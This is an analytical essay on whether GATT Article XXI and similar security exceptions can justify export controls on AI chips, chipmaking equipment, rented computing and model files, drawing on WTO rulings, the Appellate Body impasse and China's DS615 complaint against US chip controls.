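# Safety and security exceptions in trade agreements covering AI and dual-use goods: what they protect and whether they can be enforced

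## What a carve-out is, and what is traded in AI

In a trade agreement, governments promise to keep their markets open to one another, but most agreements also contain clauses that let a government break those promises to protect its security or the safety of its people. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI, and it defended the restrictions under such a clause. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its rules again, China banned exports to it of gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used to make chips and weapons. The United States can cite the clause to answer a complaint about its chip restrictions, but cannot use it to get the minerals back.

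A carve-out is a clause that exempts a class of measures or goods from some or all of an agreement's obligations. How useful it is to a government depends partly on what the government is restricting, and AI crosses borders in several forms.

### Chips, machines, rented computing and files

The most familiar form is the chip, a processor built for the huge volume of simple arithmetic that AI models need. One country often designs it, another manufactures it and a third installs it. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) reports that when China took the American restrictions to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers most global trade rules, Taiwan asked to join the talks because of its large share of the world's chip supply. Chipmaking equipment is traded separately, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.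 Governments that restrict chips tend to restrict this equipment too, since a country that cannot buy chips will try to make them.

Computing power can also be traded across borders without moving the chips. A company in one country rents time on a data centre in another, sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model or an answer. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it again. Source code is the written instructions for training and running the model. Weights and code are files that anyone can copy for almost nothing, and they cross borders without customs inspection. Chips and machines are plainly goods in trade law, but the legal status of rented computing power, weights and code is much less clear.

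Governments restrict these things mainly through export controls, which forbid the supply of listed items to certain destinations, users or uses, or require a licence for it. Most of the listed items are dual-use goods, meaning goods, software, technology and services with both civilian and military uses. The same chip can be used to analyse hospital scans or simulate a warhead, so regulators have to consider the buyer as well as the product. Jaffe describes how the US Commerce Department keeps a list of controlled items and also an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom nobody may ship those items without a licence. The rule of October 2022 extended controls to advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to support Chinese chipmaking, and covered products that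 foreign firms make abroad with American technology. In its complaint, China counted about 2,800 items on the American list, against roughly 1,800 under the international control regimes, and accused the United States of restricting civilian goods to preserve its technological lead. The United States replied that it was protecting national security. Both descriptions can be true of the same rule when it covers dual-use goods, which is a large part of why these disputes are hard to settle.

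### The promises an AI measure can break

The oldest of the relevant promises are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, printed in GATT's *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (1986). Under Article I, a member that gives any advantage to a product destined for one country must give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product destined for every other member. Trade lawyers call this most-favoured-nation treatment. The duty also covers export rules and formalities, so requiring a licence to export a product to China but not to Japan appears on its face to be a breach.

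It is uncertain whether a panel would agree, because none seems to have decided the point for a security-based export control. South Korea brought such a claim against Japan in 2019 and withdrew it in 2023. Jaffe takes the shortage of cases as a sign that governments doubt that Article I is much use against export controls. Jaffe also cites a case in which the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's limits on rare earth exports. The complainants left out Article I even though China did not plead security. But China's quotas limited exports to all countries, which weakens that evidence because there was little discrimination between countries to complain about.

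Article XI provides a stronger basis for a complaint. It bans prohibitions and restrictions on trade "other than duties, taxes or other charges", and expressly covers export licences and sales for export. The complainants in the rare earths case won on this article in 2014. The ban also covers a government's refusal to license exports of AI chips, so the government will normally need a carve-out to defend itself. Because duties and taxes are exempt, it could often tax those exports instead.

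Services come under a separate, looser treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It also makes equal treatment of trading partners a general duty. But its two market-opening commitments, access for foreign suppliers and treatment as good as domestic suppliers get, bind a member only in the sectors listed in its own schedule, according to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*. If a government never listed cloud services, it may be able to keep foreign cloud companies out without breaking a market-access promise. China's chip complaint did include a narrow GATS claim that the United States was administering its limits on the activities of American persons in an unreasonable and partial way.

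### Exclusions, exceptions and waivers

Carve-outs work in different ways, and the differences affect who has to prove what.

An exclusion means that a rule does not apply at all. GATT Article III obliges a member to treat imported goods no less favourably than domestic ones, but paragraph 8 provides that the article "shall not apply" to goods that government agencies buy for their own purposes. A defence ministry that buys only domestically built AI servers therefore does not breach Article III and does not need to justify its purchases under it. Article XIII of the GATS, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, provides a similar exclusion for government purchases of services.

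An exception excuses a breach. GATS Article XIV, for example, permits measures for aims such as public order or human health, provided the government does not apply them as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" between countries. GATT Article XXI, the security exception on which the United States relies for its chip controls, is another example. A government that invokes an exception accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that it has broken a rule, and it usually has to show that it meets the exception's conditions. How far anyone else may check those conditions in a security case is the most contested question in this area of law.

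A waiver is a decision by WTO members to suspend a rule for a time. The standard example is the waiver for rough diamonds under the Kimberley Process, a certification scheme meant to keep rebel armies from financing themselves with gems. Participants refuse stones that lack a certificate, which means refusing from one country what they accept from another. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported in 2003 that they had gone to the WTO for this reason. The European Union cites the waiver as its legal justification in the WTO notification *European Union #229 (v.4)*. Waivers expire, and a request to extend this one was on the agenda of the WTO's General Council in December 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024). In practice, members grant waivers by consensus. That was possible for diamonds, but a waiver for chip controls aimed at China would need China not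 to object.

### How a WTO dispute runs

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a dispute begins with a written request for consultations. The other government has ten days to reply and thirty to begin talks. If the talks have not settled the matter within sixty days of the request, the complainant may ask the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel. China's chip complaint of December 2022 was still at the consultation stage when Jaffe wrote.

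The respondent can delay a panel once by objecting to the first request. The United States did this on 24 November 2026, when Brazil requested a panel on additional American duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). If Brazil asks again, the members must set up the panel unless every member present, including Brazil, agrees not to.

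A panel normally has three members and is supposed to report within six months, or nine at most. The Dispute Settlement Body then gives the report legal force by adopting it within sixty days, unless all its members reject the report or one of the parties appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven, three of whom hear each case. They consider only questions of law and have at most ninety days to report.

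A government that loses gets a reasonable period to comply, with a guideline maximum of fifteen months. If it still keeps its measure, it may offer compensation. If that fails, the winner can ask the Dispute Settlement Body for permission to suspend trade concessions or other obligations towards the loser. WTO rules treat this authorised retaliation as the last resort. The deadlines add up to nearly two and a half years between the first request and the first lawful countermeasure, and real cases often take longer.

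### The empty Appellate Body

Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to stop this process before it is complete. Before 1995, under the original GATT, the loser could also do so by refusing to let the members adopt a panel report. *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff, 2023) describes how the United States and the European Union worked together to close that gap by making adoption automatic unless every member opposed it.

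The gap reopened at the appeal stage. Under the dispute rules, WTO members may not consider a panel report for adoption until any appeal is complete. Appointments to the Appellate Body need consensus, and the United States has withheld its agreement. Appellate Body members' terms ran out one after another from June 2017, and by December 2019 only one member was left, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI). Three are needed to hear a case. So when the loser appeals, nobody can hear the case, the report never gains legal force, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate.

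Not every losing party does this. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) catalogued such "appeals into the void" between 2020 and 2022, alongside disputes that went to arbitration instead and others in which the parties gave up their appeals. But any party that has not promised otherwise can do it, including the United States, which emptied the tribunal by blocking appointments. In February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on its Inflation Reduction Act tax credits at the same meeting at which it blocked new appointments for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

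On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, put forward for the 102nd time the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's seats. The United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations to which members never agreed. Members had already missed their own deadline of the end of 2024 for restoring dispute settlement, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that the ministerial conference of March 2026 in Yaoundé brought no meaningful outcome on reform. One idea that members discussed in October 2026 was to make panel reports final, which would end the blocking but leave no appeal.

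Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 signatories, including China, Japan and the European Union but not the United States, Taiwan or South Korea. A Chinese complaint about Dutch or Japanese limits on chipmaking equipment could therefore, in principle, end in a binding ruling, but the same complaint against the United States could do so only if Washington let the ruling stand.

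### Legal and effective protection

Legal protection means that a government cannot be found in breach of the agreement or face retaliation authorised under it. Effective protection means that it can keep a measure in force with tolerable losses, whatever the other side does. A security exception, if it works, provides the first kind. At present, a government outside the MPIA can get something close to that without an exception, by appealing against any ruling it loses.

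This does not ensure effective protection. If a panel fully upheld the American chip controls, its ruling would settle the chip complaint but leave China's mineral ban in place, because the ban is a separate measure on separate goods. Under the dispute rules, "complaints and counter-complaints in regard to distinct matters should not be linked", and the United States would have to bring its own case over the minerals. China could invoke the same security exception with some plausibility, since gallium and germanium also have military uses. If China lost, it could appeal to the vacant Appellate Body, because its promise to use arbitration covers only disputes with other MPIA members. The trade in chips and minerals would still be lost, even though both governments might be within their rights.

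Conversely, a large economy may keep a measure that a panel has ruled against, because its trading partners depend too heavily on that economy to retaliate.

Maruyama and Wolff propose a compromise in which no panel would judge whether a security claim was justified, and members hurt by the measure could immediately withdraw trade concessions of their own. A government that restricted AI chips would never have to defend its reasons before a tribunal, but it could keep the restriction only as long as it could withstand the retaliation.

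## The security exception and who judges it

Whether a WTO panel may judge a security claim at all depends on the meaning of one sentence in GATT Article XXI. American negotiators drafted that sentence in 1947, and the United States now reads it as leaving every question to the government that invokes the exception. Every WTO panel to face the issue has disagreed. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (Kho, McNamara and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States will not support repairing the WTO's dispute system until the question is settled in its favour.

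### The words of Article XXI

Article XXI has three paragraphs (reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, 2025). Paragraph (a) lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers action a government takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter, such as imposing sanctions ordered by the Security Council. The litigation has centred on paragraph (b).

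Paragraph (b) lets a government act in any way "which it considers necessary" to protect "its essential security interests", whatever the rest of the agreement requires. Because of the words "which it considers", the question for a panel is whether the government believes the action is necessary, not whether it is in fact necessary. The word "essential" narrows the permission somewhat, since many of a government's security interests are not essential. But the word "its" widens the permission again because, as Kho and colleagues point out, it implies that governments may define those interests differently.

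The text then lists three circumstances. The first covers action relating to fissionable materials, such as the uranium and plutonium used in reactors and bombs, or the materials they come from. The second covers action relating to traffic in arms, or in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment". A government defending chip controls would most obviously rely on this second circumstance. The third covers action "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". So far, panels have decided every case on this third circumstance.

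The agreements on services and on intellectual property contain close copies of Article XXI. The services version, GATS Article XIV bis, refers to services supplied to provision a military establishment rather than to arms. It also requires governments to inform the other members of their security measures "to the fullest extent possible", which Article XXI does not.

### How far "which it considers" reaches

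The phrase "which it considers" in Article XXI could apply only to the word "necessary". It could also apply to "essential security interests", so that a government decides what its interests are as well as how to protect them. On the widest reading, it also applies to the list of circumstances that follows, so that a government decides whether there is an emergency. Trade lawyers call a clause self-judging when the government that invokes it decides whether it has met the conditions. Article XXI is self-judging to some degree on all three readings.

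The United States interprets the security exception most broadly. *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), sets out its position in a dispute with China over steel duties. It argued that a government may take action "which it considers … taken in time of war or other emergency". On this reading, a panel can only record that a government has invoked the exception. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, the United States at first told the panel that the panel lacked authority to review the matter. It later conceded that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that there is no legal standard by which a tribunal could decide it.

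The European Union told the same panel that the phrase "which it considers" applies only to the word "necessary". On that reading, a panel could fully review whether there was a war or emergency, and could also ask whether the interests at stake might plausibly count as essential. China, which later filed a complaint about chips, accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim, but urged "extreme caution" and defended each member's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. This position suits China because it complains about other countries' export controls and also has its own.

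### The test in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

No panel had to choose between these readings for almost seventy years. The first to do so was the WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, which reported in April 2019, two and a half years after Ukraine requested consultations. Seventeen other members took part as third parties, including the United States, China and the European Union.

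Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on its trade with Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, most of which would normally cross Russia. From January 2016 Russia required Ukrainian lorries and trains to enter through Belarus, with identification seals and registration cards that officials inspected at fixed control points. Later that year it banned the transit of some goods. Russia did not argue that its measures complied with the trade rules, only that the panel had no authority to review measures Russia had taken for its security.

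In the ruling as Weiler and colleagues reproduce it, the panel began by rejecting the widest reading of "which it considers", under which a government would also decide whether the three listed circumstances were present. The panel accepted that the grammar allowed this reading, but objected that the circumstances exist to limit what a government may do and would limit nothing if the government judged them itself. It added that they are matters of fact, such as whether there is a war and whether a measure dates from it. An emergency is harder to define, but the panel treated it as a matter of fact too.

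The panel then asked whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes, however serious, qualify only if they give rise to defence or military interests or concerns about law and order. Relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 qualified easily, because the UN General Assembly had recognised that they involved armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia. The panel considered blame irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis that included its own annexation of Crimea. Russia had imposed all the restrictions after the crisis began, so it had taken them "in time of" the emergency.

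The panel next considered the interest that Russia claimed to be protecting. It took essential security interests to be those that relate to the basic functions of a state, namely defending its territory and people from outside threats and keeping order at home. Governments may generally define these interests for themselves, but they must do so in good faith and may not relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more specifically a government must explain the interests at stake. Russia described its emergency only as a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, saying that it could not disclose more. The panel found even this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict was so well known.

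Last, the panel looked at the connection between the restrictions and Russia's security interest. It required only that the restrictions not be so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect its security. The restrictions covered traffic across a border in a conflict zone, and they met this test. Russia alone could then decide whether they were necessary.

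Russia won under an interpretation of the law that it had opposed. Neither side appealed, and WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019. Both governments praised it, but the United States complained that the panel had settled the main question of interpretation in two sentences and then built a defence that Russia never made. The second complaint has some force. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article in the *World Trade Review*, also criticises the last step, arguing that the panel's reasoning about plausibility was circular and that Russia's restrictions deserved a stricter assessment. If almost any measure against the other party to a conflict counts as plausibly related to it, finding an emergency largely decides the case.

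### The rulings of 2020 and 2022

The plausibility requirement did decide part of the next case. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia cut all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar, which it accused of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, then began showing channels belonging to beIN, a sports network based in Doha. Qatar complained under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose security exception has the same wording on emergencies. According to Weiler and colleagues, the Saudi authorities had in effect prevented beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and had not prosecuted beoutQ.

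The panel, which reported in June 2020, readily found that there was an emergency. It also accepted Saudi Arabia's stated interest, protection from "terrorism and extremism", though Qatar called it vague. It found that the exception covered preventing beIN from using Saudi lawyers, which was plausibly part of a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. The exception did not cover the failure to prosecute beoutQ, because the Saudi authorities could have brought a prosecution without dealing with any Qatari, and FIFA, UEFA and other rights holders had already supplied evidence.

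Export controls tend to combine several measures, so a panel that followed the Saudi ruling could uphold some parts of the American rule of October 2022 and reject others.

Saudi Arabia appealed to the vacant Appellate Body, so the report never gained legal force. The two countries later restored relations, and in April 2022 Qatar told the WTO that it had agreed to end the dispute.

The steel cases involved a more economic security claim. In 2018 the United States imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. According to Third World Network's summary of its report, the US Commerce Department had argued that imports were weakening the domestic industry and would leave the country with too little capacity in a national emergency. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained, and panels ruled on all four complaints on 9 December 2022.

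In China's case the panel found that the duties exceeded the limits the United States had promised to observe and that exempting countries such as Brazil and South Korea was discriminatory, according to the report the WTO circulated that day. The United States pointed mainly to a global glut of steel as its emergency, and its evidence included a 2018 communiqué in which the G7 governments called for action on excess capacity. The panel was not persuaded that this was an emergency in international relations and ended its analysis of the security defence there. But it rejected one of China's arguments, holding that the WTO's rules on safeguards (temporary protection against surges of imports) did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. That holding is awkward for the governments that had answered the duties with counter-tariffs under those same rules.

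USTR responded that the United States would not "stand idly by" while Chinese overcapacity threatened its metal industries and security, the South China Morning Post reported in *WTO rules against Donald Trump's metal tariffs*. The United States appealed, and USTR's *Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* lists China's complaint as pending.

Twelve days later another panel ruled on a much smaller dispute, over origin labels. In 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, the United States began requiring labels on goods from the territory to name China, not Hong Kong, as their origin. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, note that little money was at stake and that Hong Kong brought the case mainly to defend its status as a separate WTO member. The panel compared the English, French and Spanish texts of Article XXI, concluded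 that the exception was only partly self-judging, and found no emergency. It acknowledged the concern about human rights, but neither the United States nor any other member had broken off diplomatic or economic relations with Hong Kong or China, and American measures affected only certain areas of the relationship.

Chaisse and Olaoye think this sets a high threshold, and doubt that better evidence would have helped the United States. If they are right, the emergency limb is a poor defence for AI chip controls. The two governments still trade and talk, and a control on selected technologies falls far short of a rupture like the one between Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The steel ruling leaves more room for this defence, since the problem there was the choice of emergency. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232 Tariffs* (WorldTradeLaw.net, 2022) raises the question of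 how the panel would have reasoned if the United States had cited a different emergency. A military crisis over Taiwan, for example, would fit the 2019 definition far better than a surplus of steel.

The United States also appealed against the labelling ruling, on 26 January 2023. So the WTO's members have adopted only one of these reports, the one in which the government that invoked the exception won, and no government has yet had to comply with a ruling against its security claim.

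### The case against review, and the replies

The United States also defends its position on grounds other than grammar. At the meeting that adopted the Russian ruling, it said that it had held the same view for more than 70 years, and that every member whose security measures had drawn a complaint, including the European Union and Canada, had at some point agreed. In its reform paper of March 2026, it argued that security disputes are political and that trying to settle them damages a trade organisation. It also called such litigation "futile", because no government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs for its security.

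The negotiating history is a problem for the United States because its own delegates disagreed in 1947 about whether to allow any outside review. One said it would be better to abandon the whole charter than to let governments escape it under the "simple pretext" of national security. The delegates who favoured review won a vote, and the text they supported became Article XXI. An American delegate then told the other countries that a clause covering any measure related to security "would permit anything under the sun". This is strong evidence against the widest reading, though Chaisse and Olaoye doubt that the negotiating history matters much today.

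The same delegate also gave an example that helps the United States. When the Dutch asked what an "emergency in international relations" was, the delegate described the period before America entered the Second World War, when "our exports and imports were under rigid control". So the drafters had export controls in mind as a measure a country might need while still formally at peace. But Europe had already been at war for two years, and the example does not obviously extend to long-term technological rivalry.

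Later practice does little to settle the dispute. The 2019 panel surveyed what governments had said about Article XXI over the decades and found no common understanding. It observed that most governments had invoked the emergency clause in armed conflicts or acute crises, but gave this no legal weight.

The argument that rulings are futile is harder to dismiss. The United States did not lift its steel duties when it lost, and the Saudi dispute ended through diplomacy. But compliance is only one purpose of a ruling. An injured country normally needs a finding of breach before it can ask for authorised retaliation, which could matter even if the losing government never changes its policy.

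Kho, a former senior lawyer at USTR, and colleagues warn that if other governments adopted the American reading, any of them could justify any measure by declaring it a matter of security. The United States would have no legal answer, and under its own reading China's controls on gallium and germanium would be as far beyond review as American controls on chips. Washington may be willing to accept that because it could retaliate without a ruling, which a smaller country could not do so easily.

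Under a compromise reading that neither side has embraced, the listed circumstances could bind a government even if no panel may review them. This would give the list some meaning, which answers the panel's main textual objection. But it would do little to prevent abuse, and the drafting record suggests that the drafters included the list for that purpose.

### The American proposals and Yaoundé

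Because it could not persuade panels, the United States has tried to change the rule they apply. In January 2023 it announced that it would seek an authoritative interpretation, a decision by the members on what a WTO provision means. If the members cannot reach consensus, adopting one takes a three-quarters majority. *Arrested Norm Development* points out that they have never adopted one in the WTO's 30 years.

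The United States made its formal proposal in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Under the text quoted in *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024), each government would decide for itself whether an action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present. A panel would "limit its report" to noting that the government had invoked the exception. In return, a country that lost trade could have an arbitrator calculate how many tariff concessions it might withdraw, without anyone ruling on whether the measure was lawful. The commentary welcomed the idea but questioned whether the United States was ready for the number of claims that might follow, given how often it was invoking national security.

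The Trump administration kept the 2024 proposal's ban on review. Its reform paper of December 2025, USTR's *On WTO Reform*, listed the security exception as a subject for reform. In congressional testimony the following March, Shaw (2026) described the American package as reasserting that the exception "was always intended to be self-judging". A few days before ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) again called for an authoritative interpretation covering goods, services and intellectual property. Its security section, which *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes in full, repeats the ban on review but does not mention compensation. The commentary raises the question of whether the earlier offer still stands. This matters a great deal to other members, because the 2024 version would have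 given them a quick route to retaliation in exchange for their right to a ruling, whereas under the 2026 text alone they would give up that right and get nothing in return.

The ministers did not agree to either. Kanth (2026) reports in *MC14* that the conference produced no binding multilateral decisions on reform for lack of consensus. It produced only a chair's summary with a draft declaration and work plan attached. The draft plan covers decision-making, development, fair competition and "foundational issues", a heading broad enough to include the balance of members' rights and obligations. The plan does not mention the security exception and leaves dispute settlement to separate consultations. The chair recommended that the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, adopt the draft in May.

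When the Council met on 6 and 7 May, the American ambassador said that the United States was "disappointed" with the results of Yaoundé (Barloon, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting*). The interpretation was still only a proposal in July, when South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026), written for an intergovernmental body of developing countries, warned that it would create "a zone of immunity for industrial policy". The steel duties show why developing countries worry. If no one may question a government's security claims, it can protect an industry for commercial reasons and call it defence.

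### Newer agreements without the list

In some of its regional agreements, the United States has already obtained wording closer to what it wants. Article 32.2 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, allows each country to apply measures "that it considers necessary" to protect "its own essential security interests". The clause ends there, with no mention of nuclear materials, military supply or emergencies. Article 29.2 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) has almost the same wording. The United States helped negotiate that text but withdrew before the agreement took effect. Japan, Canada, Australia and the other members kept the wording.

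Dropping the list removes the step at which the United States lost both the steel and the labelling cases. A government defending a chip control under the USMCA would not need to show an emergency or a military buyer, but it might still have to satisfy a tribunal that it was acting in good faith and that the measure was plausibly connected to its security. The 2019 panel derived those requirements from the general law of treaties, which also applies to the USMCA. The clause does not expressly forbid such a review. The United States would no doubt argue that "it considers" rules it out, and the wording gives it a better case than Article XXI does.

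Both sides can use these newer clauses in the argument about Article XXI. The United States cites its regional agreements as evidence that governments have long understood security to be theirs to judge. But governments evidently knew how to write a clause without limits when they wanted one, and the absence of a list in the USMCA suggests that the list in Article XXI was meant to limit the exception.

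Other recent agreements keep the three circumstances but broaden the exception. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union extends the military circumstance to services and technology. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian agreement whose members include China, Japan and South Korea, adds the protection of critical public infrastructure and allows action in a "national emergency" as well as an international one. A Japanese restriction on chipmaking equipment for China would therefore have more possible defences under RCEP than under the GATT, though Japan would still have to fit it under one of them. China belongs to neither the USMCA nor the CPTPP, so the American chip controls remain subject to Article XXI and its shorter list.

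## Whether AI chips, computing power and models are covered

No tribunal has yet decided whether a security exception covers controls on AI technology. China's WTO complaint about the American chip controls (DS615), filed on 12 December 2022, is the case most likely to produce an answer. China has enlarged the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025, according to a list of WTO papers kept by Taiwan's WTO Center.

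### China's complaint and the American answer

As Jaffe describes the complaint, China challenges not only the October 2022 rule but also the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its accompanying regulations and the decisions that put Chinese companies on the Entity List. In its 2025 addition, China objects that the updated American rules presume approval of licences for countries other than China and require licences for any company with its headquarters or parent in China.

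China makes claims about procedure and intellectual property as well as equal treatment and export restrictions. It says that the United States told certain chip companies to apply for licences before publishing the rule that required them, and that the controls stop patent owners from selling or licensing their patents. If a panel took the measures one by one, as in the Saudi case, such claims might survive even if the security exception covered the controls themselves. The United States would then have to explain how late publication protected its security, and could argue that early notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

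The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but repeated its view that panels may not review national security matters, citing the exceptions in the agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the case as pending and records nothing after February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Taiwan and Russia to join the talks. China has been free to ask for a panel since then. It may see little point while the United States can appeal a ruling to a tribunal that has no members, and a strict reading of the exception could also be used against China's own mineral controls.

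### Goods that supply an army

If the case did reach a panel, the United States would have to say which of the listed circumstances it relied on. In the labelling dispute, it at first declined to do so. When the panel insisted, it said that its evidence related "most naturally" to an emergency, and the panel accepted that answer as sufficient. Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, think it likely that a panel on chips would have to consider the military-supply clause instead, even if the United States did not expressly invoke it. They consider this clause the proper framework for peacetime export controls, but outdated because armies now get much of their technology from civilian companies.

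Part of the limb's wording, "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", helps a government defend restrictions on chips. The goods need not be weapons, and "indirectly" can cover a chip that a distributor buys, a server company installs and an army laboratory uses.

The word "purpose" is a bigger problem. Grammatically, the trade itself must have a military purpose; it is not enough that the government restricting it has one. A company that sells chips to a Chinese hospital is not supplying an army, even if the United States sincerely fears that such chips will strengthen one. Svetlicinii and Su base what they call the purpose test on this phrase. Under the test, a government that invokes the limb must prove that the items it restricts are traded for military use. They see this as a safeguard against abuse.

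This limb, which covers trade that supplies a military establishment, would fit some American controls better than others. The United States keeps a Military End User List of foreign parties that it considers an unacceptable risk for military use or diversion, and refusing to sell them chips comes close to what the limb describes. A licence requirement for every advanced chip bound for China is much harder to fit, because it also covers sales to universities and online shops. When the Commerce Department announced the controls in 2022, the official in charge of export administration said that China used its supercomputing capabilities to monitor its own citizens and to "fuel its military modernization". Only the second use involves supplying a military establishment.

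The United States would probably answer that China deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology, so any large stock of chips is available to its army. That risk is serious, but if possible military use were enough, this part of the exception would cover trade in steel, lorries and most other industrial goods, and the word "purpose" would exclude almost nothing.

### Proving what the chips are for

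A government with a good case may still be unable to prove it, because its evidence of a foreign army's chip purchases often comes from intelligence, which Article XXI(a) allows it to withhold. A panel that rejected the defence for lack of proof would penalise the government for using a right that the same article provides, but if it accepted a bare assertion, the purpose test would no longer filter out abuse. Svetlicinii and Su argue that the right to withhold information, together with the self-judging wording, could limit what a panel can review. They warn that a relaxed standard of proof may then allow opportunistic protectionism.

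The panel in the Russian case could accept a vague explanation because the conflict was well known, but the final user of a chip shipment rarely is. A panel reviewing chip controls could rely partly on public evidence, such as an army's published tenders or a buyer's ownership. Such evidence would support controls on named companies better than controls on a whole country.

### Two close calls

Jaffe concludes that it is a "surprisingly close call" both whether the American controls break the GATT's basic rules and whether the security exception would excuse them. The doubt about a breach is unexpected because Article XI expressly mentions export licences. Jaffe suggests the United States could argue that the drafters meant licences for sharing out a quota, not for screening buyers on security grounds.

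Past rulings make it hard to argue that export licensing does not restrict trade. In 1988 a panel found that Japan had restricted chip exports through licences that were not automatic and took up to three months. In 1999 another panel used the same reasoning to rule against India's import licences. American chip licences are discretionary, and China complains that officials usually refuse them.

A ruling on China's exports of raw materials is more helpful to the United States. The panel held that a licence can be lawful if it carries out a restriction that another provision, such as Article XXI, already justifies, and adds no further restriction. China lost because its agencies could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents, which gave them undefined discretion to refuse a licence. On this approach, if Article XXI covers the chip controls, a licensing system with clear criteria may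 not breach Article XI.

The WTO's notification practice, however, suggests that a security control is a restriction that needs justification. A 2012 decision requires members to report all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one, and the WTO's guidance includes Article XXI among the possible justifications. Jaffe knows of no US notification of the chip controls.

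The closest precedent on the facts dates from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required export licences for some destinations and not for others. The GATT's members declined to examine whether this broke Article I. They treated the matter as one of security and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to Czechoslovakia's one. Like the chip controls, the measure was a discriminatory licensing system that fell most heavily on a rival bloc in peacetime. But governments decided the case by vote early in the Cold War and gave almost no legal reasons, so a modern panel might not give the decision much weight.

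Together, these rulings make a breach of Article XI look more likely than Jaffe's conclusion suggests. It is harder to predict whether the defence would succeed, because the only decision on security-based export controls favours the United States, but the text of the military-supply limb does not clearly do so.

### An emergency instead

A government relying on the emergency limb would not have to pass the purpose test, because that limb does not depend on who uses the goods. It would have to show an emergency and then, under the panels' good-faith test, a plausible link between the controls and its security. AI's military uses would easily establish that link. Svetlicinii and Su cite a 2021 book suggesting that the United States would use this limb to defend its restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. A year later, the labelling ruling made an emergency much harder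 to show.

Timing would also be a problem. A future military crisis with China could justify new restrictions, but the United States could hardly claim that it had adopted the October 2022 rule "in time of" that crisis. If a panel accepted long-term technological rivalry as an emergency, an exception meant for unusual times would be available indefinitely.

The answer could also differ by destination. Many of the chip controls apply to every country under an American arms embargo, including Russia and China. The United States could cite the invasion of Ukraine as an emergency in its relations with Russia, so the same rule might be lawful for exports to Russia but unlawful for exports to China.

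### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia is buying a service, not importing goods, so the corresponding exception is GATS Article XIV bis, which covers services "carried out directly or indirectly for the purpose of provisioning a military establishment". This purpose test is nearly the same as the one for goods. It may be easier to meet for rented computing power, because a data centre deals with its customers continuously and can find out who they are, while a chipmaker may not know where a chip goes after the first sale.

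But a government that restricts such services may not need an exception. The GATS mainly protects foreign services and the companies that supply them, and here the Chinese companies are customers. The agreement also has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI. This may be why China's only services claim in DS615 concerns fair administration.

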